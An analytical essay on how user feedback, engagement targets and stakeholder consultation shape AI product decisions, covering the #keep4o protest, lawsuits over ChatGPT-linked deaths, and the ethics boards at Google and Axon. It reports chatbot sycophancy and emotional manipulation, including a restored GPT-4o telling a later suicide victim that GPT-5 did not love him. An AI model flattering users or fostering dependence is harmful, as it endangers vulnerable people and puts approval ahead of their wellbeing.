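On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily and challenged delusional ideas. In October the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that the new model was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that thousands of users protested the change online, often under the hashtag #keep4o, and that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours. Paying customers could use the old model again. Unlike the clicks in April, the protest was an open demand from people who could take their money elsewhere.

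Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% dependence on it as a tool. One person called the model a partner in a creative business and its removal without notice a huge blow. Others mourned a friend, or said that a chatbot character was no longer the same person on a different model.

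Many also objected to losing the choice. Posts that mentioned this loss were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (28% versus 15%). Lai concludes that the forced removal turned private grievances into collective protest. That is plausible, but the posts show only that the two kinds of language often appeared together.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used the smaller model GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The table covers the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count under two reasons.

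| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public values, such as accessibility | 25% |
| Personal support with work, study or daily life, and shared history | 11% |

The protesters had a reasonable case. Some had paid for access to a particular model and spent months learning to work with it, then lost it overnight. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could also move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In a press release, the #keep4o community complained that OpenAI did this without notice or consent, and rejected the description of GPT-4o as "emotionally dangerous". Adults are normally free to choose a comfort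 that others consider unwise, and a company that overrides that choice for their own good should at least tell them.

Neither study shows what most users wanted. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. People who were content with GPT-5 also had little reason to join a campaign against it.

### The case against bringing it back

Users who become loyal to a model because it agrees with them may defend it regardless of how it affects them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. The paper suggests that users' protest was a form of grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

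Taken too far, this argument would let a company dismiss any complaint about the loss of a product people love. It also applies to only some of the protesters, since many objected on practical grounds or on principle. It is stronger for people in a fragile state. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A small change in a model's behaviour could therefore affect many vulnerable people, although the figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of this.

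One lawsuit concerns a man named Gordon, who disliked GPT-5's lack of warmth and was relieved when GPT-4o came back. According to Futurism, transcripts in the lawsuit show the restored model telling him that GPT-5 did not "love" him the way GPT-4o did. He later killed himself. His relief at the model's return would have looked like a success in any measure of customer satisfaction, though no one can know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused to restore it.

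### Retirement

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posts under #keep4o peaked around that date, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. Software developers could still use an older fixed version, but Wu found no fixed copy of the later version used in ChatGPT.

The protesters did not save GPT-4o, but OpenAI (2026) said in its notice that their feedback had directly shaped its newer models, which offered more warmth and more control over tone. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so it had less to fear from the protesters than in August. Fortune (2026) put the remaining daily users at about 100,000, while a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima said there could be hundreds of thousands.

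The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to find it in a menu for each new conversation. According to the reprinted article, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. The public notice left this reason out. If the report is accurate, protesters had no chance to answer OpenAI's more serious objection to the model.

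### Engagement targets after GPT-5

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of the *Journal*'s reporting.

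Turley's message linked weak engagement to the safer model, which gave teams a reason to reconsider what had made it safer, although a team could also meet the 5% target harmlessly, with faster or more accurate answers. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again act more like a friend. No published document shows that anyone weakened a particular safeguard to meet the target.

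There is better evidence that OpenAI delayed a safeguard. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them.

The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to push the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Doubts about the study were fair, but a reminder is easy to add and remove. It also makes people use the product less, so a team judged on usage has little reason to try it.

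### What the lawsuits allege

The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the chatbot was involved, but not that it caused the crises. Courts are now considering whether it did.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In November lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints, according to an Associated Press report summarized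 by 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that tracks corporate misconduct.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed to handle twelve such cases together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October, following Florida's in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also argue that its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence.

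That accusation goes well beyond what OpenAI has admitted. The company says it rewarded answers users liked and failed to notice what this did to the model, while the states say it was trying to make people dependent. Internal messages could settle what OpenAI intended if they come out in court, but the question was still open on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. OpenAI's intent does not affect whether users' pressure was counterproductive.

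The lawsuits have already given some influence to people who were left out of the ratings, such as parents who never saw the conversations. A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm that its measurements missed.

### Immediate approval and later judgement

Users are good at correcting a team when they can see the fault themselves. An absurd compliment, a wrong answer or a tool that stops working is obvious, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. People may give one because the advice was good or because they wanted to hear it, and they often cannot know which until they act on it. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed with the chatbot, the other person had no chance to rate it.

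After the April update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people eventually find tiresome, but it could fail where it is needed most, with users who become dependent on a model. Many #keep4o protesters had used GPT-4o for months and still loved it, which is consistent with both satisfaction and dependence.

Users' later judgements are more useful if they cover what happened after the conversation. The companion chatbot firm could ask users a month later whether they had followed the bot's advice, how it turned out, and whether they wished they had spent less time talking to it. It should look at the heaviest users separately and try to reach people who had left. If users gave high ratings at first but had regrets a month later, the firm should trust the regrets. The harder case is a user who knows the risks, has no regrets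 and wants the old bot back. The firm cannot resolve this case by collecting more data, so it has to decide how far its promise to prevent dependence should override an adult's choice.

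## Why consulting stakeholders often fails to improve decisions

Ratings and usage figures come only from people who already use a product. A company that wants to know what those people's families think, or what anyone would want from a product it has not built yet, has to ask. Many organisations that publish advice on responsible AI recommend this kind of stakeholder engagement. Software companies have consulted users for decades, but usually for different reasons.

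### What engagement should achieve

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. They left out companies' own guidance so they could compare the advice with what companies do. The documents gave five main reasons for engaging stakeholders.

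| Expected benefit | What it means | Organisations that mention it | How much current practice contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing power | People affected by AI help decide what gets built and for whom | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting | Developers learn how a system will fit into people's lives and work | 26 | Medium, but limited in scope |
| Anticipating risks | Outsiders notice harms that developers would miss | 22 | Medium, but limited in scope |
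| Public understanding and trust | People learn what a system can do and how far to rely on it | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny | Outsiders can audit a system and report problems after its release | 15 | Low and limited in scope |

The last column gives the researchers' own estimates, which draw on their survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and their interviews with ten of them. The researchers did not measure whether engagement made any product better or safer.

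Rebalancing power changes who makes the decisions, while understanding the setting and anticipating risks change how much the decision-makers know. A company can achieve either without the other. For example, if a father tells the companion chatbot firm that his daughter talks to the bot until three in the morning, the engineers learn something useful even though he has no say in what they do about it.

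The survey sample has clear limits. Kallina and colleagues found 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers searched for related skills and then asked about AI experience. The participants were mostly men based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it. The researchers suspect that practice elsewhere is even weaker.

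### Who gets asked

Companies mostly consult the people who might use or buy their product. In the survey, 58% of respondents said they had involved typical end users. Only 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it. Some systems affect people who never use them, such as job applicants ranked by an employer's software. Only 11% of respondents had involved such people, though 32% said their system affected them.

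Of the 130 people in the sample, about 36 (28%) had worked on systems that affected the public, but only about five (4%) had involved the public. At least 31 or so had therefore built such a system without involving the public. Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it. However, so few projects involved the public that their test could easily have missed a difference.

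Companies' choice of whom to consult reflects their reasons for consulting. The most common reasons were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% of respondents wanted to give some control to the people affected. Developers, senior executives and company lawyers most often decided whom to involve, and only 14% of respondents said that someone responsible for ethics took part in that decision. The companion firm has good reason to ask its users what they want, but if it asks only them, it will not hear from parents who have watched a teenager stop seeing friends.

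When companies do look further, they often choose experts. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI companies and three outside specialists in public participation. The form of engagement interviewees mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, who were generally experts rather than members of the public. A child psychologist could tell the companion firm a lot about dependence, but might not know how teenagers at a particular school use the bot.

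Open invitations can also attract an unrepresentative group. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes how American cities consulted residents under Model Cities, a federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods. Some residents attended three to five meetings a week, which few people with a job and children could manage. According to a government study it cites, participants came mainly from the upwardly mobile working class. Their agreement to a plan was therefore weak evidence of what the unemployed, the young or the poorest residents wanted.

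Organisations with money and staff can crowd out everyone else. Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, argue that large technology companies have a lot of influence over AI guidelines and policies, while marginalised communities that AI may harm have very little. They base this on earlier research and a theory of how governments treat different groups, and did not measure influence themselves. Their subject is public policy, not product design, but the same thing could easily happen at the companion firm, where the phone maker can send a paid employee to every meeting while parents have to give up their evenings to attend.

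### Asking too late

Most outsiders first see a system after its makers have decided what it is for. In the survey, the most common ways to involve people from outside the company were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside engagement came late in development.

None of the ten described choosing a system's purpose with its intended users or others it would affect. Nearly all said their own managers or a client's managers had imposed the purpose. Three had, however, used outsiders' views to check whether the purpose was worth pursuing.

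Firms may consult stakeholders too late for them to influence basic decisions about a product. By the time parents try a prototype of a companion bot for teenagers, for example, the firm may have spent most of its money and promised a phone maker a launch date. The parents can still get a confusing menu changed, but if they object to anyone selling such a bot to teenagers, they are probably too late. The ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* had the same problem inside their own companies, because product teams often left ethics until the end.

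Companies have an innocent reason for delaying consultation, because people find it easier to judge something they can try. An interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study said that product teams got much clearer feedback because they had definite goals for the conversation. Asking early can also produce misleading answers. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers asked above all for small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was on offer and assumed they were more likely to get something small. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. An early consultation therefore has to explain the options, including building nothing.

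### A ladder of power

Even people who are well chosen and consulted early may have no way to make a company act on their advice. Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power is an empty ritual that lets those in charge claim they considered every side. She ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder. The table combines some rungs and adds examples from the companion firm.

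| Rung | What participants can do | At the companion firm |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and therapy | Nothing, because the organisers want to win their support or correct their attitudes | Parents attend a talk on why they should worry less |
| Informing | Learn about a decision | Parents receive a leaflet about the new version |
| Consultation | Give an opinion | Parents fill in a survey |
| Placation | Give advice, which the organisation can reject | Two parents join an advisory board |
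| Partnership | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | The firm and a parents' group must agree on the rules for teenage users |
| Delegated power and citizen control | Outvote the organisation or run the programme themselves | Parents hold most of the votes on whether to release a version for teenagers |

Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" when an organisation offers nothing more. Nearly everything that Kallina and colleagues' respondents described falls into these three categories. Groves and colleagues also concluded that the engagement they heard about gave participants no decision-making power.

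Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research papers on academic AI projects that involved stakeholders. Most of the projects gave stakeholders no influence over the main goals, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. University researchers don't answer to shareholders, but they may have chosen a topic and won a grant before they meet anyone the project affects.

The history of Model Cities suggests that people usually have to demand power over decisions to get it. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities came to share much power with residents, and all but one of those did so because residents angrily demanded it. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to organise a protest against the city's application for federal money. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy-making committee, and more than $20,000 a month for their organisation to pay staff and neighbourhood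 leaders. They succeeded because they could put at risk money the city needed. The parents of the companion bot's users have much less to bargain with.

The ladder measures power, not the quality of decisions. If the companion firm's users controlled the bot, they might vote to make it more flattering, as might many of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification and that people within each group, the powerful and the powerless, want different things. People on a higher rung have a better chance of protecting their own interests, but doing so may not help a company keep its promises.

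### Answers that managers do not want

Managers can also ignore or reshape the findings of a consultation. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten people, eight of whom said the results of engagement could conflict with their company's commercial interests. Seven said the results could conflict with what managers or coworkers personally believed the product should be. Nearly half said the hardest part was persuading the company to act on what they had learned.

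One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said that managers cared only about the effect on the company's reputation. Someone at a large AI company told Groves and colleagues about a very similar instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from the people consulted. Each study has only one such account, so they don't show how common this pressure is.

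Managers can have good reasons to doubt a result, such as a small sample or leading questions, and would then ask for a better study whatever answer it might produce. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a manager had such a reason, because companies rarely publish what participants told them. Groves and colleagues heard that companies see little benefit in publishing, and that some may regard their methods as commercially valuable. If the companion firm consulted 50 parents and reported only that it had "listened to families", the parents could not easily find out whether the chief executive had seen their objections.

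### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI developers against "participation-washing". Sloane and colleagues apply the term to exploitation as well as to sham consultation, and distinguish three forms of participation:

- Participation as work, in which people improve AI systems, often without knowing it or being paid. For example, many people have labelled photographs for AI developers while proving to a website that they were not robots.
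- Participation as consultation, in which designers seek opinions through short projects such as workshops.
- Participation as justice, in which designers and communities form long partnerships that benefit both.

Sloane and colleagues object to consultation partly for practical reasons. Companies often find long partnerships too expensive or worry about trade secrets, and experts often do not know how to run a consultation or whom to invite. Organisations can also end up consulting people just for show when they need to do it to get a project approved. Sloane and colleagues give the example of cities that require workshops before they approve a building, where planners may then ignore what people said.

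Participatory design began with more ambitious aims in the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. American office equipment makers then adopted the idea to improve their products and save time and money, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). Customers got better products, but the people who took part rarely gained power.

A consultation that changes nothing can still do harm. It wastes participants' time. Arnstein quoted a woman who complained that all the surveys had only earned the surveyor a wage and delayed her washing. It can also give a company an excuse to stop worrying. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described the attitude as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine". A product manager at the companion firm might find it easier to overrule the researcher who tests for dependence if they could say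 that parents had approved the bot. The consultation would then make the firm less likely to keep its promise.

Sloane and colleagues go further, saying it appears impossible to design truly just AI products under capitalism. Their paper is a short critique with examples but no systematic evidence from AI companies, and this conclusion seems too strong. Accepting it would also give companies little reason to try. Many of the practitioners who spoke to Groves and colleagues worried about tokenism and wanted to share power, but often felt unable to do so properly. If such people consult no one for fear of participation-washing, their company may miss some useful advice.

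### Google's council and conflicting demands

Stakeholders in the same system often want incompatible things. Parents might want a companion bot to alert them when a child mentions self-harm, while teenagers might stop confiding in a bot that did so. Consulting both groups would reveal the disagreement, but the firm would still have to settle it. It could choose the answer it already preferred and truthfully say that stakeholders had asked for it.

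Google's attempt to get outside advice on AI failed because of a conflict over who should give it. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would hold four meetings that year and consider subjects such as facial recognition. The announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), described the council's role as providing "diverse perspectives" and did not mention any power to change or stop a project.

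The eight members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived an old dispute among staff about military uses of AI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had already withdrawn. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that he did not consider the council the right place for this work. Google abolished the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

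Both sides had a reasonable argument. A council that advises on fairness will struggle to win the trust of transgender people if one of its members has campaigned against their interests. But Google's products affect conservatives too, and a council without any would have represented the public less well. Google's employees prevailed partly because the company needs them, and most people affected by its products lack that leverage, whatever their politics.

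The case is weak evidence about the other ways engagement can fail, such as a company ignoring advice, because the council had no time to give any. But the choice of members fits the pattern in the interviews. Google picked five academic researchers, a company head and the presidents of two think tanks, and asked for their own views. It presented none of them as speaking for a group that its products might harm.

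### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police, gave its AI ethics board a much fairer chance to work. The board included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. It could only advise, but for about four years some of its advice changed what the company did. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and set up a separate group of community representatives.

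Axon's decision on facial recognition is good evidence that an advisory board can influence a company's decisions. The board's first report, in 2019, found the technology too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025), the company's founder and chief executive, recalled that police agencies had wanted the technology, which means Axon followed the board's ethical advice against its customers' wishes.

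The board's influence ended in a dispute over drones armed with Tasers. The board considered the idea for more than a year, and in spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use a drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon was developing armed drones to install in schools and other public places, along with constant camera surveillance.

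The board had never considered such a use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without the consultation that the board's operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June.

Axon's argument for the drones was that police who can stop an attacker with a Taser do not have to shoot. Four board members had supported the trial. The company later estimated that police could have used a drone instead of a gun in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed, though it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked. The board could have been wrong about the trial, but Smith announced a far broader plan without hearing from the people his company had appointed to examine such plans. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics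 board resign* reports that he later called it unfortunate that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

The board failed because Smith could ignore it when he most wanted to act, not because Axon consulted it too late or picked people who would always agree with the company. The board had discussed armed drones from an early stage. Friedman also thought Axon had never fully accepted that its customer had to be the community a police agency serves, not the agency itself. In an interview quoted in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), he said the board had tried to persuade the company of this from the start.

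Axon did pause the project amid the resignations and wider public criticism. The members' departure probably had more effect than their vote, because it took away some of the credibility they had lent the company. But they could resign only once, and doing so meant they could no longer see what Axon was planning. In September 2022 the company introduced a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives. The following year it bought a maker of military drones and said it was still exploring the armed version, though it had none for sale.

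In December 2025 Axon also returned to facial recognition, in a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. The cameras compare the faces of people near an officer with a list of 6,341 people the police have flagged, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). The trial may be consistent with the advice of 2019, since the technology may have become reliable enough to test. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch, but Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review, the Daily Herald reported.

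### When outsiders do change decisions

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) identifies 91 cases of organisations abandoning AI systems, drawn from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of them (48 by one count and 45 by another). Outsiders can therefore influence whether a system is abandoned, as well as small details of its design.

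Most of this feedback came from outside formal consultation. In the database, it was often social media backlash, criticism from advocacy groups or investigations by journalists. Organisations abandoned 85% of the 91 systems only after putting them into use, when some people may already have been harmed. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that public pressure can influence organisations than that consulting people in advance is valuable.

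The study cannot show how often complaints succeed, because it covered only systems that organisations gave up. The 91 cases made up less than 5% of the database. Some other organisations had stopped using a system and then brought it back, or dropped it in one place and kept it in another. The study also relied on public reports, which seldom reveal everything that went into a decision.

But a successful early consultation would probably not appear in such a database. If parents persuaded the companion firm not to build a version for children, there would be no incident to record. Chappidi and Singh tried to find such cases by surveying practitioners, 28 of whom gave usable answers. These practitioners described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have abandoned. Stakeholder feedback was a reason in eight cases and ethical concerns in only three, so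 some of the feedback was probably about whether the system was useful. The sample is small, but it suggests outsiders sometimes influence projects the public never hears about.

Consultation can also improve a decision without any threat behind it. Planners working on Model Cities in Denver assumed that poor residents needed shopping lessons because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave them credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash their cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up places where residents could borrow money. Arnstein ranked consultation low, but here it corrected a mistake that well-meaning planners had missed.

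MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI on the Front Lines* describes a study of AI tools that help employees make decisions. The managers who paid for the tools and the employees who would use them often wanted different things. Developers could reconcile these interests when they addressed employees' concerns about their workflow and their freedom to use their own judgement, and employees then adopted the tools more readily.

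The managers in that study had a strong reason to listen, because a tool that employees refuse to use is a waste of money. The Denver planners likewise had little to gain from lessons that nobody needed. Engagement seems to work best when the people in charge would also benefit from getting the decision right. It is less promising when the advice would go against their interests, as it would if parents asked the companion firm to limit how long teenagers could talk to the bot. Wider use of a tool is also not an ethical goal in itself. Employees and managers could agree on software that treats job applicants unfairly, since the applicants have no say in the decision.

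### Whether wide participation is practical

Consulting many people takes time and money, and a company may lose sales if it does this and its rivals don't. The delay can also hurt people who would have benefited from the product. Arnstein listed higher costs and lower efficiency among the arguments against community control, and wrote that such arguments deserved to be taken seriously. Several people interviewed by Groves and colleagues said AI practitioners also lacked the skills for long-term work with the public.

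General-purpose models make the problem harder. Thousands of businesses may build products such as tutors, legal assistants and companion chatbots on one language model, and its developer cannot know in advance everyone they will affect. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues had brought members of the public together to discuss the possible benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it was useful.

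Sloane and colleagues see a deeper conflict between consultation and the way technology companies make money. They want to sell one product in many places at little extra cost, but good consultation depends on local circumstances and has to start again in each new place. The companion firm's lessons from parents in one country might be little help in another, where teenagers use the bot differently.

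Design teams can partly address this by asking narrower questions. The interviewee whose project lacked focus thought starting from a specific technology might have led to a better discussion. A model's developer could ask people who have recovered from an eating disorder how the model should respond to questions about extreme diets. They would not need to understand how the model works, just as Denver's residents did not need to understand town planning to explain why they used the local stores. Firms that build tutoring or companionship products on the model could then hold their own consultations, since they know more about who those products will affect.

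This approach suits decisions about how a model behaves in a particular situation, but is much less suited to decisions such as whether to train a more powerful model or how fast to proceed. Such decisions could affect nearly everyone, including people who will never use the model, and no company can credibly choose a few dozen people to speak for the rest.

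## Safeguards and how they have held up

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing AI companies that adopted a safeguard with similar companies that did not. Most of the evidence comes from single companies or from older fields such as spaceflight, oil drilling and pollution control. It is hard to tell from this evidence how much a safeguard helps on average, but easier to see how safeguards fail.

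### Consulting people before choosing a purpose

Kallina and colleagues want guidance on responsible AI to specify when consultation should start, whom it should include and how much power it should give them. In their view, it should start before a company has chosen a system's purpose and continue after release. AI practitioners should help write the guidance because they know about constraints such as safety rules, but companies should not be able to weaken it for commercial reasons. Groups that represent the people most at risk should have real power over the text. With such guidance, an employee could show reluctant managers a list of required steps.

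They also propose separate names for activities that companies now lump together. "Participatory development" would require a company to involve affected people who do not use the product, while "expert involvement" would mean consulting professionals. The companion firm could no longer describe a meeting with two child psychologists as participation by families, at least if someone outside the firm checked.

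Their strongest proposal is to legally require companies to complete an impact assessment at the very start of a project, explaining how they chose the system's purpose and what part affected people had in the choice. The survey gives some support for relying on law. Only 28% of respondents had consulted stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but that group ranked legal compliance as their second most important reason for doing so. However, companies may treat the assessment as paperwork. Kallina and colleagues cite research in which technology companies saw European privacy law mainly as a legal and commercial risk, not an ethical duty.

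The table lists six ways to improve a consultation.

| Measure | Failure it targets | How a company can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Consult before choosing the purpose | Participants can change only details | Choose privately, then hold the consultation |
| Include affected people who are not customers | The company hears only from people who pay it | Invite those most likely to agree |
| State in advance what participants can change | Participation-washing | Offer influence over trivial matters, or break the promise |
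| Use independent facilitators | Managers steer people towards the answer they want | Hire a facilitator who hopes for more work |
| Publish what the company did with the input | Managers ignore unwelcome findings | Leave the main objections out of the summary |
| Disclose investors' and partners' interests | Participants do not know which options are already closed | Disclose the interest but not the demand |

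Several of these are standard advice in public planning. The International Association for Public Participation attaches a promise to each level of involvement. Even organisers who only consult people promise to tell them how their input influenced the decision.

Such promises can fail even when a head of state makes them. In 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told 150 randomly chosen citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of their 149 proposals, and his government weakened or dropped many others. At their last meeting, the citizens rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The promise gave them a definite standard for judging Macron, though it did not bind him.

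Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high exaggerated more if the other person knew about this incentive, and that person did not discount the advice enough. The companion firm should still tell parents that a phone maker is waiting for the app, but it should also let someone else run the meeting.

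### What a thousand Americans changed at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to include the public in decisions about how a language model behaves. It trained its early models partly with a "constitution", a list of staff-written principles that a model uses to criticise and compare its own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

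The participants roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote on statements and identifies those with support in every group. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a public constitution, and about half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the researchers left out the statements on that issue. This was reasonable, but it left Anthropic without public guidance on one of the hardest questions.

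The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on a standard test covering nine social categories. Few consultations include such a comparison, so few have evidence this good of what the participants changed.

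The effect on Anthropic's main product was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from the project. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. Anthropic had included people who were not customers, worked with an outside partner and published the results. But it had not promised to use the results, so the project was still consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

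### A named person who can stop a launch

A release gate blocks a product's launch until the product meets written conditions. It addresses the failure at OpenAI in April 2025, when testers could report doubts about an update that made the model flatter users but could not delay its release. Requiring one named person to approve the launch also prevents managers from spreading the responsibility across many people.

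Pressure from a customer can still defeat a sign-off requirement, as happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. A presidential commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, but his refusal did not stop the launch because another manager was able to sign instead.

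At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has reduced the risks. In November 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so. OpenAI has cancelled at least one release, a model called Astra 6.1, because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Customers would have disliked those faults too, so this was an easier test than a harmful model that customers loved would be.

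Companies can also remove their own gates, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. A gate is harder to remove if a law or a contract with an outsider requires it.

### Paying people for safety

Bonuses for speed draw effort away from testing, so a company could reward safety as well. Microsoft tried this after serious security failures. From July 2024, cybersecurity work determined a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses. This gives executives a reason to protect that work from other deadlines, but there is little public evidence on whether it has improved security.

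How well safety bonuses work depends largely on what the company measures. Transocean owned the *Deepwater Horizon*, the oil rig that exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because its overall incident rate was low, and it called 2010 its best year for safety. After public criticism, senior executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

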